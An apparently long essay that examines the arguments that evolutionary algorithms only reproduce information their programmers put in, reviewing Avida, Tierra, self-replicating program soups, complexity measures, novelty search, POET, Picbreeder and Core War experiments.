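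Dembski and Marks reply with an argument they call the search for a search. They argue that a helpful landscape is rare among all possible landscapes, so finding one requires at least as much information as it saves. This repeats the same assumption one level up, since it treats the world's landscape as a random draw from all the possible ones. One can still ask why the world has regularities at all, but that question would also arise in a lifeless universe, and answering it would not show that anybody designed a particular wing.

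The measure can also err in the opposite direction, by understating the programmer's contribution. Suppose the subroutines of Deutsch's student are so good that one random program in a thousand makes the robot walk. The endogenous information is then only about 10 bits, and no search of that space can have more active information than that. The student may have put months of creative work into the language, but the baseline already includes that work, so the measure leaves it out. A critic could start from a larger space, such as all strings of machine code, but then the result depends on which baseline the critic picks.

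### How much adjustment a search needs

In practice, programmers contribute a good deal. Jeavons, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oxford, says that evolutionary methods generally give satisfactory results only "after a great deal of adjusting, tuning, and development". Programmers have to choose the population size, for which there is very little published guidance, and the mutation rate, which hurts the search if it is too high or too low. They may also have to choose the order of the variables, because the problem may not specify one and neighbouring variables tend to stay together when crossover cuts the string.

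Even harmless-looking choices matter. A common rule selects parents with probability proportional to their fitness. If two designs score 1 and 2, the better one has a 67% chance of being picked. If the programmer adds 10 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the chance drops to 52% and selection barely favors the better design. Many programmers therefore select by rank instead. Jeavons also quotes Jansen's doubt that settings fixed in advance can give satisfactory results at all, so the program may need rules for adjusting them during a run.

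Some problems stay hard even then. In Jeavons's example, some variables describe a lock and others describe its key. Once a basic key fits, changing any single variable will probably stop the key from fitting, so every working pair is a local peak. Escaping requires coordinated changes to both parts, and somebody has to restructure the fitness function or the algorithm to make such changes likely.

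This is good evidence that designers usually have to supply the searchable space. It is weaker evidence that they supply the solution, because a mutation rate contains no description of a lock. Jeavons also overstates the limits of the technique when he says people apply it only to problems with a few tens of variables. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes a case of an evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert, a task that usually requires neural networks with very many adjustable values.

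Jeavons was writing in a symposium on a book by the theologian Erkki Kojonen, who argues that biological evolution and divine design are compatible. He does not deny that evolution happened. He suggests that if biological landscapes turn out to be unusually favourable to it, this would be another example of fine-tuning, like the apparently precise settings of the physical constants. One can reject that inference and still accept everything he reports about algorithms. Engineers tune their algorithms because they want a particular result soon, on a limited budget, and it is unclear how far their experience applies to a process with no deadline and no required result.

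### Results that surprised their makers

If programmers supplied the solutions, they should recognise the results. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for cases in which they did not recognise them, and published 32. In many of these, the fitness function failed to capture what its author wanted.

| What the researchers wanted | What the program rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures that walk | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some adding a somersault |
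| Virtual creatures that jump | The height reached by the block that started lowest | A top-heavy pole that toppled and swung its foot into the air |
| A repaired sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Smooth braking for landing aircraft | Low forces in a simulation | Forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and sometimes recorded them as zero |
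| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms at a single point |

In each case the programmer supplied a badly worded goal but not the solution. The aircraft case also bears on Häggström's argument, because the regularity that the search exploited was a bug that nobody had put there to help. So even inside a computer, an environment can contain useful information that no one intended.

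In his 2018 article *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, Marks rejects the claim in the title and replies that such results are no real surprise. He describes a simulation in which he and his colleagues used evolution to maximise how long a swarm of prey, called Dweebs, lasted against a swarm of predators, called Bullies. One Dweeb led the Bullies in circles while the rest huddled in a corner, and when it died another took its place. The self-sacrifice surprised the programmers, but Marks says it was one of the possible solutions they had programmed in.

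That is true only in the sense that the encoding could express it. The weasel program's encoding can express every 28-character phrase in capital letters, but choosing the alphabet is not the same as writing those phrases. Marks's own formula reflects this distinction. It measures active information relative to blind search of the whole space, so merely including a solution in that space contributes none.

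The hardest case for Marks comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he had the system test each mutant in isolation and remove any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. He switched to random inputs like those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. Ofria had supplied the instructions and the world, but he supplied neither the goal nor the solution, because he was trying to prevent faster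 replication.

The anecdotes also support Jeavons. The virtual creatures walked properly only after their programmer, Karl Sims, let each body settle before scoring began, and Ofria needed three attempts at his filter. Much of the human contribution to a finished design may be repairs like these, which the programmer makes after seeing a search go wrong.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from about 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, so the collection cannot show how often searches surprise people. Surprising results also need not be complex. A tall body that falls over has hardly any organisation, and an empty list has none. Ofria's organisms come nearer to adaptive complexity, because they had to detect the test and stop copying themselves in response.

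## Experiments with self-copying programs

Ofria ran his digital organisms in a system called Avida. In Avida and similar systems, researchers can read every program, trace its ancestry and rerun the experiment with one rule changed, which nobody can do with fossils. This lets them remove a human contribution and check whether the result still occurs.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written himself and called the ancestor.

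Short patterns of instructions that do nothing when executed mark the ancestor's beginning and end. The ancestor first finds both patterns, subtracts one address from the other to get its own length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. A loop then copies the instructions into the block one at a time. A "divide" instruction gives the copy its own processor, and the parent starts on the next copy. Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Random bit flips provide the variation, and Tierra does not score the programs.

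Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying loop and 1110 marks the program's end, so flipping one bit turns the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions, leaving out the copying loop. Its offspring can still reproduce, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code. The short program's search for a copying loop continues into neighbouring programs and finds one there. The parasite does its host no direct harm, but it reproduces faster and competes for the same space. If hosts become scarce, most parasites find no loop within range, and their numbers fall until the hosts recover.

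Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced for a while and then disappeared. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying loop, the loop does not return control to the parasite. It replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

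Parasites also kept the population diverse. Ray switched off mutation and let hosts of 20 different lengths compete. Only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

Ray planned none of these relationships, and he wrote the ancestor only to test the simulator. But he chose the rules that allowed a single bit flip to produce a parasite, including the search for patterns in neighbouring programs. He also designed the instruction set to tolerate mutation, because he thought almost any change to ordinary machine code would break a program.

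Ray's settings also strongly affected program length. With equal time slices, a shorter program finishes copying itself sooner and leaves more offspring. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware publication Messenger. When Ray gave longer programs enough extra time to favour them, lengths usually rose to several hundred instructions and levelled off, although one run passed 23,000. When the setting favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

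Program length is a poor guide to adaptive complexity. The first parasite is simpler than its host, since it arose by losing a part. The hyper-parasite is better evidence of adaptive complexity because its changes work together to do something the ancestor could not.

### Avida and the EQU function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test whether self-copying programs could evolve a function that needs many coordinated instructions. They wrote an ancestor with 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 as filler. It could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions.

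Avida gives each organism strings of 32 binary digits as inputs, and rewards it with extra processor time if it outputs a correct logical combination of them. Only one of the language's 26 instructions, "nand", is a logical operation. It gives 0 where both inputs have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build all the other logical functions from it.

The researchers rewarded nine functions. The two easiest each doubled an organism's supply of processor time, and harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ, and every digit has to be right. It takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

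Each population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor and ran for almost 16,000 generations, as measured by the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested about 21 million different programs each on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned rewards. This result fits the mathematics of flat landscapes.

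Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage in full. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these was step 110, which destroyed the organism's ability to perform the simple NAND function. Only two organisms ever had the resulting program, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism lost EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that program. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it appeared. Populations can therefore sometimes cross a small fitness valley in two steps, at least when mutations are as frequent as they were here.

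To find out how many instructions EQU needed, the researchers replaced each of the organism's 60 in turn with one that does nothing. EQU failed in 35 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. These results are strong evidence of adaptive complexity, which a high score alone would not be. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004) points out that the program also meets the biochemist Michael Behe's definition of "irreducible complexity", a system of several interacting parts that stops working if any one of them is removed. Behe had used such systems to argue against Darwinian evolution, but this one evolved from parts that had earlier uses.

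### Who built the ladder?

The obvious objection is that the researchers built in a series of rewards leading up to EQU. Marks and his colleagues call these rewards "stair steps" of active information and observe that Avida does worse without them. They also report that a simple evolutionary search using the same prior knowledge can find EQU with far less computation than Avida. Their browser program *Minivida* lets visitors try a simplified version of Avida. In 2014 Winston Ewert, a former student of Marks, criticised Avida again, along with four other models of evolution, prompting the rebuttal *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014).

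Lenski and colleagues had expected the complaint that they "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires this arrangement, because under the theory complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. Natural environments reward partial functions too. An animal whose eyes have no lens can still tell light from shade, which may be enough to avoid a predator. On this view, the failure of the populations rewarded only for EQU confirms the theory.

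The two sides hardly disagree about what happened in the experiment. The rewards for simpler functions were a design input, and EQU did not evolve without them. But they did not contain the solution, because they depended only on a program's output and gave no information about which instructions to use. The successful populations evolved many different programs, which needed between 17 and 43 instructions for EQU. None of the eight simpler functions was essential on its own, since each was missing from at least one organism whose offspring was the first in its population to perform EQU.

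The critics have a stronger case when they object to the size of the rewards. The researchers gave larger rewards for functions that needed more nand operations, and even the smallest reward doubled an organism's energy. A single mutation with so large a benefit would be remarkable in most living populations. So Avida shows that selection can build a complex function when the steps toward it are well rewarded, but biologists need other evidence that a particular organ had such steps. The finding about simpler searches matters less here because it suggests that Avida is an inefficient way to design logic circuits, which was not its purpose.

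### Copiers without an ancestor

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that already copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying could begin without such a program. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search. In the 1990s, Andrew Pargellis also observed them arising in Amoeba, a system of random programs.

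The main experiment uses BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, only ten are instructions, and two of those copy a byte. The researchers fill a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs them as a single program. It then cuts the combined program in half and returns both halves to the soup. Since programs and data share the same memory, a running program can overwrite itself or its partner.

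Selection begins without a fitness function, as soon as a program writes itself over its partner. There are then two copies, each of which can do the same to its next partner. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

The researchers then tried to rule out luck and mutation as explanations. Takeovers were about as common without background mutation. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, which removed all randomness after the start, about half the runs still had a takeover. Copiers present at the start could not account for this. A single working copier planted in the soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, but only three of 1,000 runs without a planted copier had a takeover that early. Agüera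 y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

The copiers are simple. One example consists mainly of a short loop that moves the writing position back one byte, copies a byte there, moves the reading position forward and repeats. This writes the program backwards, but the copy matches the original because the program is a palindrome. More capable copiers sometimes replaced earlier ones, but the researchers describe their evidence for growing complexity as anecdotal.

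The results depended heavily on the programming language, which people had supplied. In a version of Forth where a single instruction can copy itself into the neighbouring program, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. No takeover occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose even after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string would have about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of being a copier, although other working copiers must improve those odds somewhat. In both versions of SUBLEQ, a copier planted by the researchers could spread easily. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the BFF interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions,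 stays fixed throughout.

### A revised account of the first copiers

Two years later, a Google team that included two of the original researchers changed part of the explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a test that recognises a copier directly, before it has spread. The test runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. They used it to compare the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact.

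| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Random sampling can therefore find a copier much faster than the soup does, but only with a suitable mix of bytes. A person who understood the language chose the mix in the last two rows. The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. When every byte value was equally likely, the soup was almost six times faster than sampling. Much of its advantage may come from the mix of bytes it produces, since sampling from that mix did even better than the soup.

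Small random mutations gave a similar pattern. Changing one byte in 200 at a time produced a copier after 1.9 million programs when byte values were drawn from the best mix, but only after 950 million when all values were equally likely.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether the first copiers came from fragments joining into larger and larger pieces. They cancelled any interaction that took this process beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying at all, but they did not take over. Copiers therefore need interaction to spread, but the first one can appear without it. The 2024 experiment still shows selection starting without an ancestor or a fitness function, but the first copier now looks like a chance find among short programs rather than the product of gradual improvement.

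### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined a random start with tasks like Avida's. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them among 32 niches. Each niche had a polynomial for its programs to calculate, such as 2*n* or *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops. A program that gave correct answers for three test inputs got to interact more often, but it still had to copy itself because the system provided no copying operation.

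The first successful copiers used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for anything else. The number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later copiers used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory and needs only a few bytes of set-up. They tolerated mutation better, so they took over even without tasks, but they took over sooner when solving tasks brought more interactions. The number of solved tasks then rose.

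When the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction, programs evolved a loop that repeated an instruction for copying one byte. This more elaborate method took over consistently only when there were tasks to solve.

This experiment also bears on the dispute about ladders. In one interaction in 20, a program's partner came from the whole population, so code could move between niches. Without this exchange, programs solved only linear polynomials. When the researchers gave the whole population a single task at a time, 32 times as many programs worked on it, but these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Partial credit for numerically close answers didn't help, presumably because a program that gives nearly the right number may need more than a small change to give exactly the right one.

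People chose the 32 tasks, but the search determined which solutions led to which others. Cicala and colleagues traced a common route through the niches, from 2*n* to *n*² + *n*, then to 2*n*² + *n*, and later to the cubic polynomials. When they gave new populations the tasks in this fixed order, it worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than a sequence the researchers had ordered by apparent difficulty, which began *n*, *n*², *n*³.

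Populations solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers built copying into the system than when it had to evolve. With copying built in, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. An engineer who only wants the answers would therefore do better to supply the copying mechanism.

### From a working mechanism to larger designs

A single clear success can refute a claim that something is impossible. The Avida lineage refutes the claim that random mutation and selection cannot assemble dozens of interdependent parts unless somebody writes the solution. The soups refute the claim that selection needs a hand-written copier to get started. Neither result depends on how closely the programs resemble living things.

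These experiments give little reason for confidence that self-copying programs could evolve much larger designs. The first organism to perform EQU in the traced lineage had 60 instructions. The Z80 programs could never exceed 32 bytes, which Cicala and colleagues list as a limitation along with the similarity of the tasks. With 64 niches, some programs computed sixth-degree polynomials, but people had to provide the additional niches. Avida's organisms likewise have no further function to gain once they perform all nine. In Tierra, the organisms create new problems for each other without anyone adding tasks, but the responses Ray described were mostly small changes to an 80-instruction program. A much larger design would need a long series of useful intermediate steps, and in the experiments that produced the most complex functions, people wrote the list of tasks.

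## Tests of whether complexity keeps growing

Some of Tierra's programs grew to thousands of instructions, but a long program may consist mostly of junk. To find out whether evolution in a computer levels off, researchers need a measure of complexity that excludes junk and works throughout a run. They have developed several, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Counting the instructions that matter

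The physicist Christoph Adami, who helped to create Avida, developed a measure called physical complexity. It is roughly the amount of a program's code that has to be the way it is for the program to behave as it does. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, gives a version that changes one instruction at a time. Take a program of ℓ instructions in a language that has 32 different ones, as Tierra's does. For each position *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of instructions, out of 32, that could stand there without changing the program's behaviour. Then

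*C* = ℓ − Σ log₃₂ *n*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the positions. If only the present instruction works, the logarithm is 0 and the position counts in full. If all 32 work, the logarithm is 1 and the position counts for nothing.

Suppose a program has four instructions. Two cannot change, one has a single working alternative, and the last can be anything. The values of *n*ᵢ are 1, 1, 2 and 32, so *C* = 4 − (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 1) = 2.8 instructions, or 14 bits. Adding a hundred junk instructions raises both ℓ and the sum by 100, so *C* stays the same, and random code that does nothing has a complexity of zero.

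Testing one change at a time can miss backup parts. If a program contains two copies of something it needs, breaking either one alone makes no difference, so the test counts neither. Standish therefore also tested combinations of changes. In the worst case he found, this fuller estimate was 58% higher than a count of the positions where changes mattered. The result also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Tierra's programs interact, so Standish ran them against each other in pairs and grouped those with the same effects.

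High physical complexity is weak evidence of adaptive complexity, because the measure does not test whether the parts work together. If "behaviour" means the score, the letters of the finished weasel phrase do not work together, yet the phrase has the maximum physical complexity for its length because changing any letter lowers the score. A plateau in physical complexity is better evidence that adaptive complexity has stopped growing, since a larger mechanism usually needs more code that cannot change without altering behaviour.

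Standish applied the measure to a Tierra run in which processor time was proportional to program length, so that long programs had no handicap. The run executed 6 billion instructions. Within the first 1.4 billion, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. Of the 26 kinds of behaviour in his sample, the most complex, at about 70 instructions, was that of an 80-instruction program present at the start. A 397-instruction program that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run had a complexity of only about 34, so more than nine tenths of it was junk.

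Standish notes that the run was not especially long and that useful code may need more time to build up in the junk. Still, the organisms had plenty of spare room and put nothing in it that affected their behaviour.

### Counting adaptations that last

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long components of organisms persist in a population without measuring how the organisms work. A component can be a gene or a whole genotype, depending on the system. Its activity is the number of time steps it has remained in the population.

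Some useless components last by luck. To allow for this, the researcher makes a second, neutral run with the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but picks at random which organisms reproduce and which die. If hardly any gene in the neutral run lasts longer than 200 steps, a gene that passes 200 steps in the real run has probably lasted because it helps its carriers. The rate at which components pass this threshold is the "new activity", an estimate of how fast useful novelties appear.

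In 1998 Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder used these statistics to sort systems by whether their adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. Total activity and diversity rose strongly over time in the fossil record but showed no such trend in two artificial systems, Evita and Bugs.

The first artificial system to pass the test without human help was Geb, a simulated world in which neural networks control agents that move, fight and reproduce. Nobody scores the agents, and selection comes mainly from the other agents. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported the pass and argued that the next step should be to look for faults in the test. He named two, the main one being how it corrected for chance. In *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, he changed the test to correct each component separately, and Geb passed again.

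Other researchers can accept this result and still doubt that Geb's agents kept getting more complex. The number of adaptive components can grow because each organism contains more of them or because there are more kinds of organism, so a world that kept producing new but equally simple species could pass. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, also argued that the statistics have limits for detecting Darwinian evolution. He proposed checking family records instead, to see whether relatives tend to have similar reproductive success, as they should if they inherit traits that affect it. This tests for selection, and he did not intend it to measure progress or complexity.

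A finite run also cannot justify the word "unbounded". A curve that rises throughout the run may flatten later, and no fixed test can certify complexity above a certain limit. Geb's pass is good evidence that a computer can keep producing useful novelties for a long time without a list of tasks, but it is little evidence of how complex those novelties are.

### Measuring several things at once

In 2019 Emily Dolson, Ofria and two colleagues published MODES, a set of measures for separate components of open-ended evolution. The researcher first discards lineages that die out soon, since their mutations may be useless, and then strips each surviving genome of everything that does not affect fitness. MODES then measures how many of the stripped genomes have changed since the last check, how many have never appeared before, how diverse they are, and how many working parts the most complex one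 has. It has the same problem with backup parts, and its results depend on how long a lineage must survive to count.

In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) used a similar count of working parts. In their simulation, DISHTINY, cells on a grid collect a resource and use it to copy themselves into neighbouring squares. A cell can keep its offspring in its own group or make it start a new one, and the researchers gave medium-sized groups extra resources. They evolved 40 populations for 101 periods of three hours each and studied one closely because its groups had an unusual asymmetrical shape.

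They measured complexity by disabling one instruction at a time, letting the altered organism compete with the original, and counting the instructions whose loss reduced fitness. They also compared each period's organism with the population of the period before and sorted the organisms into ten body forms.

Sometimes the measures of complexity all rose together. In period 14, a larger, symmetrical body form appeared and the number of essential instructions jumped from 25 to 43. But between periods 11 and 12, the number had risen from 11 to 27 with no change in body form. The bar-shaped form of period 15 had 12 fewer essential instructions than the form before it but used 17 signals instead of 6, so two reasonable measures of complexity moved in opposite directions. A later form had fewer than 10 essential instructions, compared with more than 30 in its predecessors, and one organism of this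 form was clearly fitter than the population it came from.

The number of essential instructions peaked at 48 around period 39 and then declined, while the genome grew from about 800 instructions to about 1,500. Part of the decline may be an artefact, because later organisms ran more slowly and the competitions became less sensitive. Fitness rose in 57 of 100 comparisons with the previous period, fell in 20 and showed no clear difference in 23. Some of the losses became gains when the researchers added the other strain that had evolved alongside, so the organisms had partly adapted to each other.

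This is a single lineage, chosen for its appearance, so it can't show how often complexity and fitness diverge. But it is enough to refute the assumption that they always rise together, so rising scores alone don't show that anything became more complex.

### Does selection push complexity upwards?

The most complex living things today are more complex than those of three billion years ago. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea distinguished two ways this could have happened. In a driven trend, lineages in general tend to become more complex. In a passive trend, they have no overall tendency to gain or lose complexity, but life started close to the minimum, so it could spread only towards greater complexity.

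A random walk illustrates the passive case. Suppose every lineage starts at the minimum complexity and is equally likely to move up or down one unit at each step, but cannot go below that minimum. After 100 steps the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum, and after 10,000 steps about 80. Average complexity grows without any push toward it, but a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many steps.

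Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that the trend toward complexity in nature is passive, meaning that most ecological niches do not favour greater complexity. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus still outnumber everything else and live in more kinds of places. Many lineages have become simpler, such as cavefish that lost their eyes. Infectious tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils descend from mammals but now live as single-celled parasites. Miconi accepts that selection drove particular increases, such as that of the primate brain, which uses so much energy that it could hardly have grown by accident.

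A trend can be passive even if every lineage is under strong selection, as long as some are selected for simplicity and others for complexity. Selection is also needed to preserve working parts, which mutation would otherwise destroy. So random drift from a simple start could explain the direction of the trend, but it could not produce a complex organ such as an eye.

Larry Yaeger and his colleagues tested the distinction in Polyworld, a simulation where agents with evolving neural networks compete for food. They compared ordinary runs with neutral ones that had the same timing of births and deaths but ignored fitness. Under selection, the complexity of the networks at first rose faster than in the neutral runs. Once the agents coped well enough with their world, selection held complexity roughly steady, while the neutral networks kept drifting upwards. Complexity was measured from the patterns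 of activity in a network, whether or not the activity was useful, so the later drift is not growth in adaptive complexity. The experiment suggests that selection favours complexity while it brings a benefit and then resists further change.

Miconi points out that a passive trend toward complexity also needs explaining, because evolution in computers seems strongly biased against continued growth. For evolutionary computation, this point matters more than the argument about the fossil record.

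### Searches that keep changing the goal

If selection stops rewarding complexity once organisms are good enough, one remedy is to stop rewarding a fixed achievement. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards designs for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their best-known experiment, published in 2011, evolving neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary search scored each network by how close the robot finished to the exit, which favoured robots that drove into a dead end beside the exit. Novelty search instead scored each network only by how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, the ordinary search in 3, and a search that chose parents at random in 4.

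So a sensible-looking goal can be worse than none. But Lehman and Stanley still decided what counted as different behaviour, and they chose something closely related to solving mazes. When they left an opening in the outer wall of another maze, robots could keep earning rewards by wandering around outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. The enclosed maze had contributed to that advantage, because a robot in an enclosed space eventually runs out of new places other than the exit.

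POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates its own tasks. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and makes random changes to the course, adding stumps, gaps and rough surfaces. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, which POET keeps improving, and POET periodically tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the course's own walker, it replaces that walker.

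In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move forward without fully standing up. POET put a copy on a new course with stumps, where it had to stand upright to get over them. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it beat the one that had stayed there, and it improved further with more practice. The original walker had been stuck at a local optimum, which its copy escaped by training on a harder course. Without such transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses that its designers classed as extremely challenging.

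These transfers resemble the exchange of code between niches in the Z80 experiment, which was also necessary for the harder tasks. In POET, people no longer had to write the list of tasks, but they still chose the walker's body and the kinds of obstacle. POET could therefore generate harder courses of the same sort, as long as the body could complete them, but not a task that required hands.

### Picbreeder, with people and without

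Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, much as Dawkins bred his biomorphs. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, the program produced mutants of them, and after some generations visitors could publish a result for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, and between 2008 and about 2016 users bred thousands of images, including faces, insects and cars. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one car's ancestry back through a frog and an eye to a face. It also notes that evolutionary searches aimed directly at Picbreeder's images had failed to reproduce them.

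Picbreeder's users did all the selecting, so it is unclear how much of its success depended on them. Earle and colleagues, several of whom work at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, rebuilt the system and replaced the users with vision-language models, which can interpret images and text. In each session, a model looked at 100 published pictures and either chose one to continue from or started afresh. It then selected among 15 candidates at a time and published a picture with a title at the 20th generation. Other copies of the model rated the pictures. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran for 2,000 sessions, with six repeats of each version.

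To compare the archives, the researchers had a model describe every picture in a sentence and convert the sentences into points, so that similar descriptions lay close together. They measured how widely the points spread and made a similar measurement on the images themselves. They also measured the balance of the family tree, which is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

| Who selected the pictures | Spread of descriptions | Visual spread | Balance of family tree |
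|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.540 |
| Models with no assigned personality | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| Models with 10 personalities | 0.698 | 0.605 | 0.373 |
| Models with 100 personalities | 0.710 | 0.659 | 0.473 |
| Models with 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.476 |

Without personalities, the models produced an archive hardly more varied than one made by choosing at random, though more of its pictures were recognisable. It contained dozens of trivial variations on the same fox or fishbone. The models kept returning to the same parents and took smaller steps than people did. One of their lineages also ended in a car, but the pictures leading to it included a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) says people were better at noticing a promising accident, refining it and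 then making a larger leap.

The researchers then had a language model write up to 1,000 personality traits and gave the model a random one at the start of each session. With ten traits, the models each kept to their own part of the archive. One that was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" filled its part with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, a model seldom found a picture that already suited it, so it had to build on work that models with other traits had started. The spread of descriptions then slightly exceeded the human figure.

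That last result is less impressive than it looks, because between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were noisy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing recognisable. Such patterns were almost absent from the other versions. Earle and colleagues suspect that they work like optical illusions, which the models interpret and describe in different ways. If so, part of the extra variety is only in the captions. The 100-personality version may be the better result, since its gains in visual spread were nearly as large.

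Models replaced people as the selectors in this experiment, but people still designed the encoding and the interface, and the models had learned about pictures from enormous amounts of human material. Even with that advantage, the models repeatedly returned to familiar images in a search space where human visitors had kept finding new ones.

### An arms race between programs

Competition changes the goal without anyone having to judge what is interesting. Core War, a programming game from 1984, puts programs called warriors into a shared memory, where each tries to make the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors over a series of rounds. In each round, a language model wrote and modified candidates, and the search kept those that did best against the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers made 96 runs, each starting with a different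 human-written warrior.

Evolving against a single fixed opponent produced specialists. Separate searches against each of 294 human-written warriors produced winners that together could beat or tie with 96% of them, but the average winner beat or tied with only 28%. When warriors evolved over successive rounds against a growing list of opponents, they became better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one beat or tied with about 85% of them.

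The warriors' behaviour, measured by their results against 317 human opponents, became more alike across the 96 runs as the rounds went on. Their code did not, so the runs seem to have produced similar strategies through different programs, much as insects and mammals evolved different eyes. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Behaviour also changed less from round to round within each run, which the researchers partly expected because each added opponent matters less as the list gets longer.

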